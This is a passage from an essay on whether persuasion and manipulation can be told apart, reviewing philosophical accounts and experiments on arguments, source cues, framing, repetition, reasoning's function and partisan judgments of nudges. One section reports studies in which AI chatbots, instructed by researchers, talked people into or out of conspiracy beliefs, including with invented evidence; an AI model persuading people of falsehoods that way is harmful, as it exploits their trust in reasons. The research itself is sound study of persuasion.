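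A drawback of Noggle's account is that nobody who is sincere in this sense counts as a manipulator. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely believes in the racial fears he stirs up isn't manipulating his audience, though he may be doing something worse. He says the same of advertisers who believe their own advertisements, and of children who sulk because they think their wishes matter most. Mike isn't a manipulator on this account either, because Barnhill describes him as believing that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. A skeptic can fairly complain that Noggle has kept the line by excluding some of the cases that people most want to condemn. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standard counts, and if so, no definition will match all of it.

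People also don't always know their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. If Joan is manipulating them, then people can't always tell when they are manipulating someone, and the influencer's standard loses one of its advantages.

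Outsiders are in a worse position to judge. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones already is and ought to be, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that people should examine their own consciences, and he doubts that manipulation is a good candidate for blame and punishment. The line may still be real, but the version that best survives the skeptic's rejoinder is hardest to apply to strangers, who include nearly all the persuaders people most want to regulate.

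## What experiments show about reasons and other influences in persuasion

Whether argument and other influences are as enmeshed as Cohen thinks is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have been running experiments on it for more than forty years. Outsiders can rarely check a speaker's intentions, but psychologists can measure how a message affects listeners. They can change either the speaker or the arguments while keeping the other the same.

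### Two routes or one

The best-known psychological theory of persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments for a position, which people do more when they are motivated and able to. People who think hard take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their opinion depends mostly on how good the arguments seem. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise or looks. Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions formed by the central route to last longer and predict behaviour better.

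The model doesn't support equating the central route with persuasion and the peripheral route with manipulation. A father who accepts a vaccine because his doctor recommends it has taken the peripheral route, but that doesn't mean anyone manipulated him. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) explain in their summary of the model that the same feature of a message can also work in several ways. A spokeswoman's good looks may be a mere cue, but in an advertisement for a beauty product they may be evidence that the product works. In a 1983 experiment they describe, people considered arguments more carefully when an attractive source presented them. Attractiveness increased agreement with strong arguments and reduced agreement with weak ones, so it made people more responsive to reasons even though it was not itself a reason for the conclusion.

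Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also describes two ways of thinking. In systematic processing, people examine all the relevant information they can. In heuristic processing, they apply simple rules such as "experts know best" or "argument length equals argument strength". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that people prefer heuristic processing because it is easier, and turn to systematic processing only if they still feel less confident than they want to be. If the doctor's advice makes the father confident enough, he may not study her figures.

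Chaiken emphasised that people use both systematic and heuristic thinking to reach accurate opinions, and she later added that they can use both to defend opinions they already hold. They may trust only experts who agree with them, for example, or study a long report just to look for mistakes. She didn't consider systematic thinking rational and heuristic thinking irrational. Careful thought therefore doesn't guarantee that a person is responding to reasons, and someone making a quick judgment may respond to them quite well.

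Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson rejected the division of persuasion into two processes. They held that people always use an "if-then" belief to reason from evidence to a conclusion. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that governments should ban the coolant freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be illegal, so she accepts the conclusion because of the argument. Another believes that experts are usually right, so he accepts it because of who is speaking. Kruglanski and Thompson think both listeners reason in the same way from different evidence.

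If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, psychology offers no boundary between processes that philosophers could use to separate persuasion from manipulation. But their theory is also a problem for a skeptic who relies on the ubiquity argument, because it reclassifies much supposedly non-rational influence as evidence. Some of that evidence may be bad, since they count as relevant whatever the listener believes is relevant. For example, if a man believes that people with foreign accents are usually lying, that "if-then" belief makes a speaker's accent count as evidence for him.

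### Good arguments and expert sources

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied arguments and expertise separately. They told 145 University of Missouri students that the university was considering policy changes, then played them a recording that argued for a compulsory final exam in each student's main subject. Half the students heard that the changes would begin the next year, when the exam could affect them, and half that they would begin in ten years. The same man read every version of the recording, but half the students heard that it came from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school.

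Half the students heard eight strong arguments based on statistics and other data. One was that declining test scores had recovered at universities that introduced the exam. The other half heard eight weak arguments based more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The table gives each group's average attitude on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. Students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

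| Message | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students who heard strong arguments supported it much more than students who heard weak ones. It made almost no difference whether strong arguments came from the commission or the high-school class. When the exam was ten years away, the source mattered more, and the difference between strong and weak arguments was no longer statistically significant.

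This is good evidence that arguments can have an effect of their own, though each group had only about eighteen students, so small effects of expertise could have gone unnoticed. The students also judged the speaker's qualifications partly by his arguments. On an 11-point scale, they rated him 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger gap than between the commission (6.8) and the high-school class (5.7). A skeptic might say that good arguments work by making the speaker look impressive, but this probably explains only a small part of the result, because the official source hardly affected students who expected to face the exam.

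A more serious worry is that Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if they had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and as weak if they had produced mostly objections. The experiment therefore shows that students are persuaded by arguments that people like them find convincing on reflection, which Gorgias could have accepted. Still, a recovery in test scores at several universities is plainly better evidence than one friend's career, so the students' reactions matched a difference in the arguments themselves.

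An earlier experiment by Chaiken (1980) gave similar results. People with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more when they heard more arguments, whether or not they liked the speaker. For people without a stake, the change depended instead on how likable the speaker was. Petty and colleagues kept the number of arguments at eight because listeners can notice that there are many arguments without considering any of them, so the number can act as a cue.

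Later research has supported the effect of personal relevance less consistently. Blair Johnson and Alice Eagly combined the existing studies in 1989 and found that people with more at stake were more persuaded by strong arguments, but not consistently less persuaded by weak ones. A dissertation on the same question, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, calls the findings "somewhat unstable". Stiff reviewed the evidence in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues* and preferred a theory in which attention expands with demand, so people may take in arguments and cues together.

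In a related study from 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that people who enjoy thinking distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. Many Labs 3, a large project, failed to reproduce this in 2016. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu succeeded the next year with a revised procedure. Charles Ebersole and colleagues then tried that procedure on 1,219 people in nine places and found a much smaller effect. These disputes are mostly about who attends to arguments and when, and they cast less doubt on whether arguments matter at all.

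### Expertise as a reason

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran tested how a source can affect careful thinking. They gave people a description of an answering machine and said the description came from either Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, or a brochure for K-Mart, a chain of shops. The description made a strong, weak, or ambiguous case for the machine. Some people believed their opinion was important, and others believed it wasn't.

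People who thought their opinion was unimportant relied only on the source. Among the others, when a clearly strong or weak description contradicted what the source led them to expect, only the description mattered. When the description didn't contradict the source, both had an effect. When the description was ambiguous, the source also changed how they interpreted it, so the same details prompted more favourable thoughts if they seemed to come from the magazine.

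This is the best experimental support for Cohen's picture of enmeshed influences, because the source affected how people interpreted the arguments. Yet it isn't clear that they did anything irrational. A magazine that tests products has less reason to overpraise a machine than a shop that sells it, so it makes sense to read an ambiguous sentence more favorably in the magazine. Chaiken and Maheswaran call the effect a bias, but it would be a mistake only if people gave the source more weight than it deserved, and the experiment didn't establish how much weight it deserved.

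Kruglanski and Thompson showed that people can also think carefully about expertise. They examined thirteen leading experiments on the two-process theories and judged that in every one the cue was easier to take in than the arguments. In nine, the cue also came first. Perhaps people who weren't trying very hard had used the information about the source because it was brief, not because it was about the source.

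To test this, they replaced the usual line about the speaker with a one-page résumé. In one version, Mr Whittaker, who supported a compulsory final exam, had worked on university curricula. In the other, he had worked on physical education for young children. Students who thought the exam might affect them supported it more if he was the curriculum expert (an average of 0.22, against −0.95 for the other résumé, on a scale from −4 to 4). His background made no reliable difference to students who thought it wouldn't affect them. This reversed the 1981 pattern. In a second experiment, all the students thought the exam might affect them, and the expert's advantage disappeared if they had to memorise a nine-digit number while reading.

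In these experiments, expertise persuaded people who had the motivation and attention to consider it, as one would expect an argument or other reason to do. The father may likewise accept the doctor's advice because he has thought about what she knows and whom he should trust. If so, the influence of her white coat can't simply count as non-rational, although the coat would still affect him if an actor wore it.

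Not all psychologists accepted the single-process theory. Kruglanski and Thompson defended it in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, their reply to fifteen commentaries, including ones by Petty and by Chaiken. But a philosopher doesn't need to settle how many processes there are, because both sides accept that someone can change the source of a message without changing its arguments, and both predict that changing either one can affect opinion.

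### Wording and repetition

A change of wording is harder to see as a reason. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of every 100 people lived through surgery, and others that 10 of every 100 died. The longer-term figures were also equivalent, given as survival in one version and deaths in the other. Surgery offered a better chance of living for five years, but radiation carried no immediate risk of death.

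Overall, about 18% chose radiation when the figures described survival, and about 44% when they described deaths. The wording affected the physicians about as much as the patients. Levy would treat a doctor's choice of wording as an implicit recommendation, but this is less convincing for a questionnaire from researchers who weren't advising anyone. For many of the people who changed their choice, something other than the medical facts probably decided it.

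Framing doesn't always have such large effects. Sammy Almashat and colleagues found in 2008 that it had no significant effect on young adults who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. In 2012, Daniel O'Keefe and Xiaoli Nan combined 32 comparisons, with 11,814 participants, and found no significant difference in effect between messages about the benefits of vaccinating and messages about the disadvantages of not vaccinating. Unlike the doctor's two descriptions of complications, those messages aren't factually equivalent, so the result doesn't show that her wording is harmless. Still, the lung-cancer study isn't enough to conclude that her wording decides what parents do.

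Repetition can also affect people who have the knowledge to resist it. In 2015 Lisa Fazio, Nadia Brashier, Keith Payne and Elizabeth Marsh showed students statements, some of them false, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. The students later rated how true old and new statements were on a six-point scale, then took a knowledge test. They rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones even when the test showed that they knew the right answer.

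Familiarity is weak evidence of truth at best, and it should count for nothing once someone remembers what a kilt is. The finding therefore supports the skeptic's claim that non-rational influence can work alongside knowledge. But Brashier and colleagues reported in 2020 that the effect disappeared for people who knew the facts if they had judged the statements' accuracy when they first saw them. In 2018 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found no effect for absurd claims such as "The Earth is a perfect square", though Doris Lacassagne and colleagues found a small one in 2022 after showing people such claims several times.

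### Removing the facts

Reasons may also change minds without much help from framing or repetition. The political scientist Alexander Coppock has run many survey experiments that compare people who read an argument or evidence with people who don't. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues that people on opposite sides of politics usually shift their views in the direction of the information, by similar, small amounts.

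One of these experiments, which he published with Emily Ekins and David Kirby in 2018, used five newspaper opinion pieces. Readers moved about half a point on a seven-point scale toward the writer's view, and the effect was still there a month later. Their views on other issues hardly changed, which suggests that they responded to the articles' arguments and hadn't just become more agreeable. But each article also had a named author and a prose style, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reasons.

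Experiments with AI come closer, because researchers can instruct a chatbot to leave out one part of a conversation and keep the rest. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that talking to an AI model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among 2,044 believers. Costello and his colleagues then tried to find out why.

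In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI model. The experiment randomly varied the model's instructions or what participants were told about the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
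|---|---|
| Standard: the AI tries to persuade, with evidence and arguments | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. In that version, the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. When the model was instructed only to inform, it used about as much evidence as in the standard version and made much less effort to build rapport, yet belief fell by as much.

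The experiment shows that a persuader can remove most of the warmth without losing most of the effect, and that removing the evidence reduces the effect much more. The Pittsburgh doctor who said that stories and relationships, not data, change minds would not have predicted this. However, the participants were paid volunteers typing to a computer rather than parents in a clinic.

The version with short replies had half as many words and about a third fewer factual claims, yet its effect was no weaker. This counts against a reply a skeptic could make, that a long list of facts impresses people whether or not they assess it, much as Chaiken's rule about the length of arguments suggests. The version that announced the AI's purpose bears on the view that manipulation is hidden influence, since whatever changed these people's minds didn't depend on concealing that purpose.

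Costello and colleagues ran a second experiment with 903 people to test whether conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and 11.8 after a single tailored message, but only 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The small fall without evidence in the first experiment is therefore hard to interpret. An earlier version, also titled *Just the facts*, reported no effect in the no-evidence condition. If there was an effect, the stories may have caused it, or people may have given some weight to the AI's testimony that the theory was false, and testimony can be a reason.

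Combining three experiments, Costello and colleagues also found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, though belief still fell by about 11 points among those with fairly low trust. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found comparable results when participants thought they were talking to a human expert rather than an AI.

These results show the effect of apparent reasons, which may be false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told the AI to argue either for it or against it. In the first of three experiments, belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made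 it much less effective at promoting the theories. A persuader who invents evidence can therefore exploit people's responsiveness to reasons without bypassing it, much as Renzo thinks Iago does.

### Why "often" is not "always"

The skeptic who uses the ubiquity argument says that persuasion is never free of non-rational influence. The experiments show that persuasion often mixes reasons with non-rational influences, and that some of these influences, such as framing, can change decisions. But neither these results nor the finding that repetition makes claims seem truer shows that every successful persuader depends on non-rational influence.

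These experiments also could not show that anyone has persuaded by reasons alone. Even the AI that only informed people had to put its facts in some order and use some tone. The experiments can only estimate how much difference a particular influence makes, and their estimates are imprecise. In *Just the Facts*, the comparison between informing and persuading could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so leaving out the rapport might have reduced the AI's effect by a few points or not at all.

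A defender of the line can do without pure cases, however, by asking how much a listener's opinion depends on the quality of the arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1976 experiment by Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock in which distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so. The distraction gave listeners no reason to believe anything, but it interfered with their response to reasons by making their opinions depend less on the quality of the arguments. Attractiveness, also a non-rational influence, had the opposite effect in the 1983 experiment and improved people's response to reasons.

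The doctor could use the same comparison to test her own methods. If parents agreed as readily when she gave them poor arguments as when she gave them good ones, her warmth or her hurry would be influencing them too much. She would have to decide beforehand which arguments were good, and the practitioner who opposes vaccines might choose differently. But they could both agree that advice about car seats shouldn't persuade anyone to accept or refuse a vaccine, and test whether it did.

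## The theory that reasoning exists to persuade

Listeners often respond to the quality of arguments, but that doesn't explain why people can produce and judge arguments at all. The traditional answer, which goes back to the Greek philosophers, is that reasoning helps each person to know more and decide better. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed instead that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments to convince others and evaluate the arguments others use on them. In their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they added that people also use reasons to justify their own conduct.

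Mercier and Sperber use "function" in the biological sense, meaning the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. Human feet are good for both walking and running, but their shape suits walking better, which is evidence that walking is their main function. Similarly, Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can help a person thinking alone, but they argue that its strengths and weaknesses make more sense if it evolved for argument.

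A skeptic can use this theory to deny that rational persuasion is a neutral alternative to influence. If the theory is right, the doctor who gives the father reasons is using an ability that evolved to get other people to agree. Mercier and Sperber write that skilled arguers are "not after the truth but after arguments supporting their views". *Should Mercier and Sperber change the way we teach and study reasoning?* points out that this view fits well-established rhetorical accounts of argument.

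The theory also appeals to skeptics because it ultimately bases all acceptance of arguments on an intuition that the conclusion follows from the premises. Mercier and Sperber hold that people are never aware of the process behind this intuition. Most people find Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" convincing at once, while philosophers still argue about whether and why it is a good argument. The intuition that a conclusion follows is close to the sense of fit that Futter attributes to Gorgias.

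Neither point shows that there is no principled line between persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion doesn't require neutrality, and someone who badly wants to win can still offer reasons that other people can assess. An unconscious process can also be accurate. People can't observe how they recognise a friend's face, but they usually recognise the right person. The question is how well people's intuitions distinguish good arguments from bad ones, and experiments can help to answer it.

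### Arguing for one's own side

The best-known evidence for the theory is that people look mainly for arguments that support what they already think. When researchers in the 1980s and 1990s asked people to defend their views on questions such as what causes school failure, most didn't anticipate objections. But people can find objections to views they don't hold. When researchers showed mock jurors a verdict different from the one they had reached, nearly all of them could argue against it.

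Reasoning alone often doesn't correct this. In one experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), people quickly answered logic problems, then had to justify each answer and could change it. On one problem, 141 of 164 people kept their first answer. Of those who started with a wrong answer, 17% changed it, compared with 13% of those who started with the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

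Mercier and Sperber argue that one would expect this bias if reasoning evolved to convince others, because a speaker who wants agreement gains little by searching for reasons against her own claim. The bias would be a strange defect if reasoning evolved to improve each person's own beliefs.

The bias is a problem for accounts that judge persuaders by their intentions. Breakey's Anna knowingly left out inconvenient facts, but a doctor with an ordinary bias toward her own side may never think of them. The father still hears a one-sided case, but neither Noggle nor Breakey would call the doctor a manipulator, because she isn't trying to mislead him or deliberately withholding anything.

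### Four cards

On some problems, people with this bias do better when they argue with each other, though one might expect them to become more stubborn. The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the most famous of these problems in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to test the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other."

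The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on the back of that card could break the rule, because the rule allows a consonant to go with an even number.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the problem to 143 undergraduates, 32 of them working alone and the others in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals found the answer, compared with 75% of the groups. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, only about four in ten groups would include such a person, so some groups probably worked out the answer together.

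Mercier and Sperber doubt that the other members simply deferred to whoever seemed cleverest. They say that, in the transcripts, most people changed their minds only after the others had thoroughly convinced them that they were wrong. They add that general intelligence correlates only modestly (0.33) with success on the problem, so deferring to the cleverest member wouldn't have worked very well.

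The result counts against the view that persuasion is only a contest of force. The groups presumably included confident people and shy ones, arguing in all sorts of tones. If confidence and tone had decided the outcome, an answer that few people reach alone should usually have lost.

Unlike most public disputes, though, the card problem has an answer that people can demonstrate to each other. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi asked Argentine psychology students to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, first alone and then in groups. Average accuracy rose from 71% to 78% for arguments about ordinary facts, and from 67% to 77% for arguments for or against abortion.

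Massolo and Traversi also compared two ways groups might reach their answers. Under "truth wins", a group adopts the right answer if even one member has it. Under majority rule, it adopts the view of a large majority. Truth wins better fitted the groups' answers to the factual arguments, but majority rule better fitted their answers to the arguments about abortion. Massolo and Traversi tentatively suggest that students may have been defending their positions on abortion instead of discussing the logic.

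Even the factual result is less encouraging than the label "truth wins" implies. When only one member of a group started with the right answer, the group ended up with it 27% of the time. In the abortion study, 92% of the students supported abortion rights, and two-thirds of the groups contained no opponent. On Mercier and Sperber's own account, argument works poorly in such groups, because people who already agree tend to give each other more reasons for the same view without examining them.

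### Other people's arguments

Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. In their first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their answers. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and told her that she had originally given a different answer.

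Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes earlier. They rejected more of their arguments for wrong answers (66%) than for right ones (41%). In a second experiment, with 174 people, 58% of those who missed the switch rejected their own argument, and the rates for wrong and right answers were 69% and 43%.

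Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some participants weren't paying much attention, since those who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems. Inattention might explain why the others missed the switch, but not why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

A more worrying feature of the design is that whenever someone's real answer was wrong, the researchers attributed the right answer to her. She therefore had the right answer in front of her only the second time, and comparing it with her real answer may have helped her as much as believing that the argument was someone else's. Still, the comparison wouldn't have helped if she had been unable to tell good arguments from bad.

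### Why listeners have to be careful

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues had already given an evolutionary reason to expect listeners to discriminate. They argue that listeners usually want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on the listener and may do better with a falsehood. If listening did people more harm than good, they would stop, and speaking would then be pointless. Communication has lasted, so listeners must on average be able to protect themselves.

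Sperber and colleagues call this protection epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which listeners decide whom and what to believe. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what they already believe. This vigilance is compatible with trust. People on a crowded street, for example, trust each other not to collide partly because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

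Arguments are useful when a listener won't take the speaker's word. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does. Because she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She is openly trying to change Andy's mind, but she does it by giving him evidence he can weigh against everything else he knows about Steve.

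This half of the theory helps defenders of the line, and a skeptic can't easily accept the other half without it. Arguments are worth producing only if they sometimes convince people who would otherwise not believe the speaker. If bad arguments convinced these people as readily as good ones, listening would give them no protection, and they would do better to ignore arguments. So an ability to persuade by argument could have lasted only among listeners who can, to some extent, tell good arguments from bad.

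The reasoning applies only to averages, though, so communication could survive a good deal of successful manipulation. People keep using email, for example, even though some messages are frauds, because the rest are useful enough.

Some psychologists have doubted that people check what they hear unless something prompts them to. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meanings of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants distracted at that moment later tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed first and checked afterwards. Sperber and colleagues answer that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues used statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the effect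 disappeared.

Vigilance toward the speaker could still distort how people judge an argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's status affects how much effort listeners put into understanding her reasons, but not how good the reasons seem to listeners who put in the same effort. A competent audience should find a mathematical proof equally convincing whether it comes from a scoundrel or a saint. In an experiment they report, people seemed to rate equally strong arguments the same whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering-machine study suggests that the prediction is too simple for ambiguous evidence.

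### How gullible people are

Mercier extends the argument to advertising, propaganda and demagogues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. In his article *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), he writes that vigilance makes people "largely immune to mass persuasion".

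Some evidence supports Mercier. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American political campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Mercier's claim that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience is more doubtful. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic decades later than Germans born earlier or later. But they also found that indoctrination had worked best where antisemitism was already common, as Mercier would expect.

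Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people tend to resist new ideas, but argues that Mercier underestimates how effective self-interested manipulation and deception can be. Mercier thinks that changing a resistant mind takes long-established trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. Confidence tricksters know this too, and work hard to imitate the first two. Mercier admits he once gave twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor and didn't have his wallet.

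Even if Mercier is right that mass persuasion rarely succeeds, the failures don't show that the successes came from good arguments. Vigilant people also reject true messages, such as that vaccines are effective, and Mercier thinks they do this more often than they accept false ones. On his account, the father hesitates because he is vigilant. The practitioner who opposes vaccines could exploit that vigilance by hinting that drug companies pay the doctor. If the hint is false, it may make the father more suspicious but worse at judging what the doctor tells him.

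### Other explanations of reasoning

Critics accept much of the evidence but dispute what reasoning evolved for. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Evans allows that reasoning may have begun as argument. If so, he says, people later began using it for reflective thinking and important decisions.

Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, argue that reasoning originally served to improve each person's knowledge and decisions, but that it evolved to do this in groups. They compare it to pack hunting, in which each wolf hunts to feed itself and its young but gets more food by hunting with others. Similarly, people who argue can divide the work of finding reasons and catch each other's mistakes. On this view, a bias toward one's own side is useful because each person looks hard for one set of arguments and leaves the rest to others.

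Wald and Smith admit that their theory is hard to distinguish from Mercier and Sperber's by experiment, because both predict that people will reason better in groups. Their main argument against the rival theory is that early humans would seldom have been in the situations it requires. This is a guess about the distant past, as they more or less acknowledge.

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (2020), the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that Mercier and Sperber haven't adequately defended a premise they need, which is that people gain an evolutionary advantage by getting others to share their beliefs. That advantage isn't obvious. Someone who wrongly thinks a mushroom is safe gains nothing by convincing her family of it, and would be better off if they convinced her it was poisonous.

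Some scholars also doubt that natural selection produced these features of reasoning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes is convinced that reasoning has a social function, but less convinced that genetic evolution gave it one, according to Cognition and Culture's *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*. People might instead have learned habits of argument from each other and passed them on. In *The enduring enigma of reason*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes questions whether the bias toward one's own side is an adaptation.

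Mercier and Sperber respond to the general worry that evolutionary stories are untestable by pointing to predictions of their theory that could have failed. For example, if people had turned out to be bad at judging arguments in a debate, that would have counted heavily against the theory. This is a fair answer, but passing such tests doesn't rule out rival theories that make the same predictions.

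The dispute weakens the skeptics' case more than the defenders'. Skeptics who say that reasoning is really for influence rely on the claim about its original function, which is the most speculative part of the theory. Defenders can rely on the finding, which Wald and Smith also accept, that people often tell good arguments from bad when they disagree.

### From what reasoning is for to how people should use it

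Even if Mercier and Sperber are right about the origin of reasoning, it doesn't follow that the best argument is the one that persuades the most people, because an ability can have standards that don't come from what caused it to evolve. If people had first learned to count in order to cheat each other at trade, seven and five would still make twelve.

The same gap limits what defenders of a principled line can take from the theory. Even if vigilance evolved to protect listeners, getting past it isn't necessarily wrong. For example, friends planning a surprise party get past the vigilance of the guest of honour, who is usually pleased.

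The theory does offer defenders a way to describe the difference between persuasion and manipulation without requiring persuaders to be impartial. Barbara wants to win, but her remark about New York works only if Andy checks it against what he knows and finds that it fits. The school officials who visited Odorizzi wanted him to sign while he was exhausted, before he could check anything. On this description, the doctor can persuade the father without manipulating him even if she remains biased, as long as he can question her, take his time and hear from someone who disagrees. But those conditions may not be enough if a persuader hides facts the listener needs, as Iago does with the handkerchief.

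## Whether people agree on what counts as manipulation

Two doctors who watch the same consultation may disagree about whether their colleague manipulated a father. A line between persuasion and manipulation is principled only if people who want different outcomes can apply it in the same way, and researchers can test whether they do.

The skeptics' arguments predict different patterns of agreement. If people apply the label according to their politics, they should find a tactic manipulative when it serves a cause they oppose and acceptable when it serves their own, and they should mostly agree when they have nothing at stake. If the concept is too vague or too varied to mark a boundary, they should disagree even about characters in a film, and their loyalties shouldn't predict their judgments. If people share a workable concept, independent judges should agree on most cases and disagree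 on a minority, and their judgments should change when the form of influence changes, regardless of who benefits. The results could be mixed, since people can share a concept and still apply it unfairly to their opponents.

### One nudge, two parties

Complaints about government nudges came mostly from the left in Britain under David Cameron and mostly from the right in the United States under Barack Obama. A Guardian headline warned of mind control, and a Fox News commentator called the Obama administration's use of nudges "propaganda and mind control". In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) tested whether people were judging the technique or the government that used it.

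In their first experiment, American adults read neutral descriptions of five nudges, such as enrolling people in a programme automatically and letting them opt out. The researchers randomly paired the nudges with examples, some serving liberal aims, such as getting poor people to claim food stamps, and others conservative ones, such as getting rich people to claim tax breaks. Participants had to put the example aside and judge the nudge "as a general approach to public policy". They rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six ratings into one index.

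Participants did not disregard the example. The table shows the estimated shift toward a person's own side in this experiment and three others, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

| Participants | What varied | Shift among the very liberal | Shift among the very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative examples | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Whether the Obama or Bush administration enforced the policy | 0.51 | 0.60 |
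| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | School programmes on safe sex or on intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The first experiment gives the firmest result. The result for the experiment about presidents barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and missed it when the analysis included 73 people who already knew of the policy. The result for the mayors also missed the threshold. Still, all four results point the same way, and experienced officials did no better than the public.

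These are the best experiments for the political critic, but they support only the claim that people apply the label with bias. The index combined answers to six questions, one of which asked about manipulativeness. The answers were closely correlated, so ratings of manipulativeness probably shifted too, but the index can't distinguish judging something manipulative from opposing it.

In the first two experiments, some people also read descriptions with no political example or named president. In those cases, their politics were almost unrelated to their ratings (correlations of 0.00 and −0.06). Left and right apparently did not disagree about the technique itself, which is hard to explain if calling something manipulation only expresses political allegiance. However, this doesn't prove that people agreed, because those with more libertarian views liked nudges less even without a political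 example.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also did not compare nudges with arguments. A better test of the line between persuasion and manipulation would be to have partisans rate both a lie and an accurate leaflet from the party they oppose. If they rated the lie much more manipulative, they would be using a shared distinction, even if they were too harsh on both.

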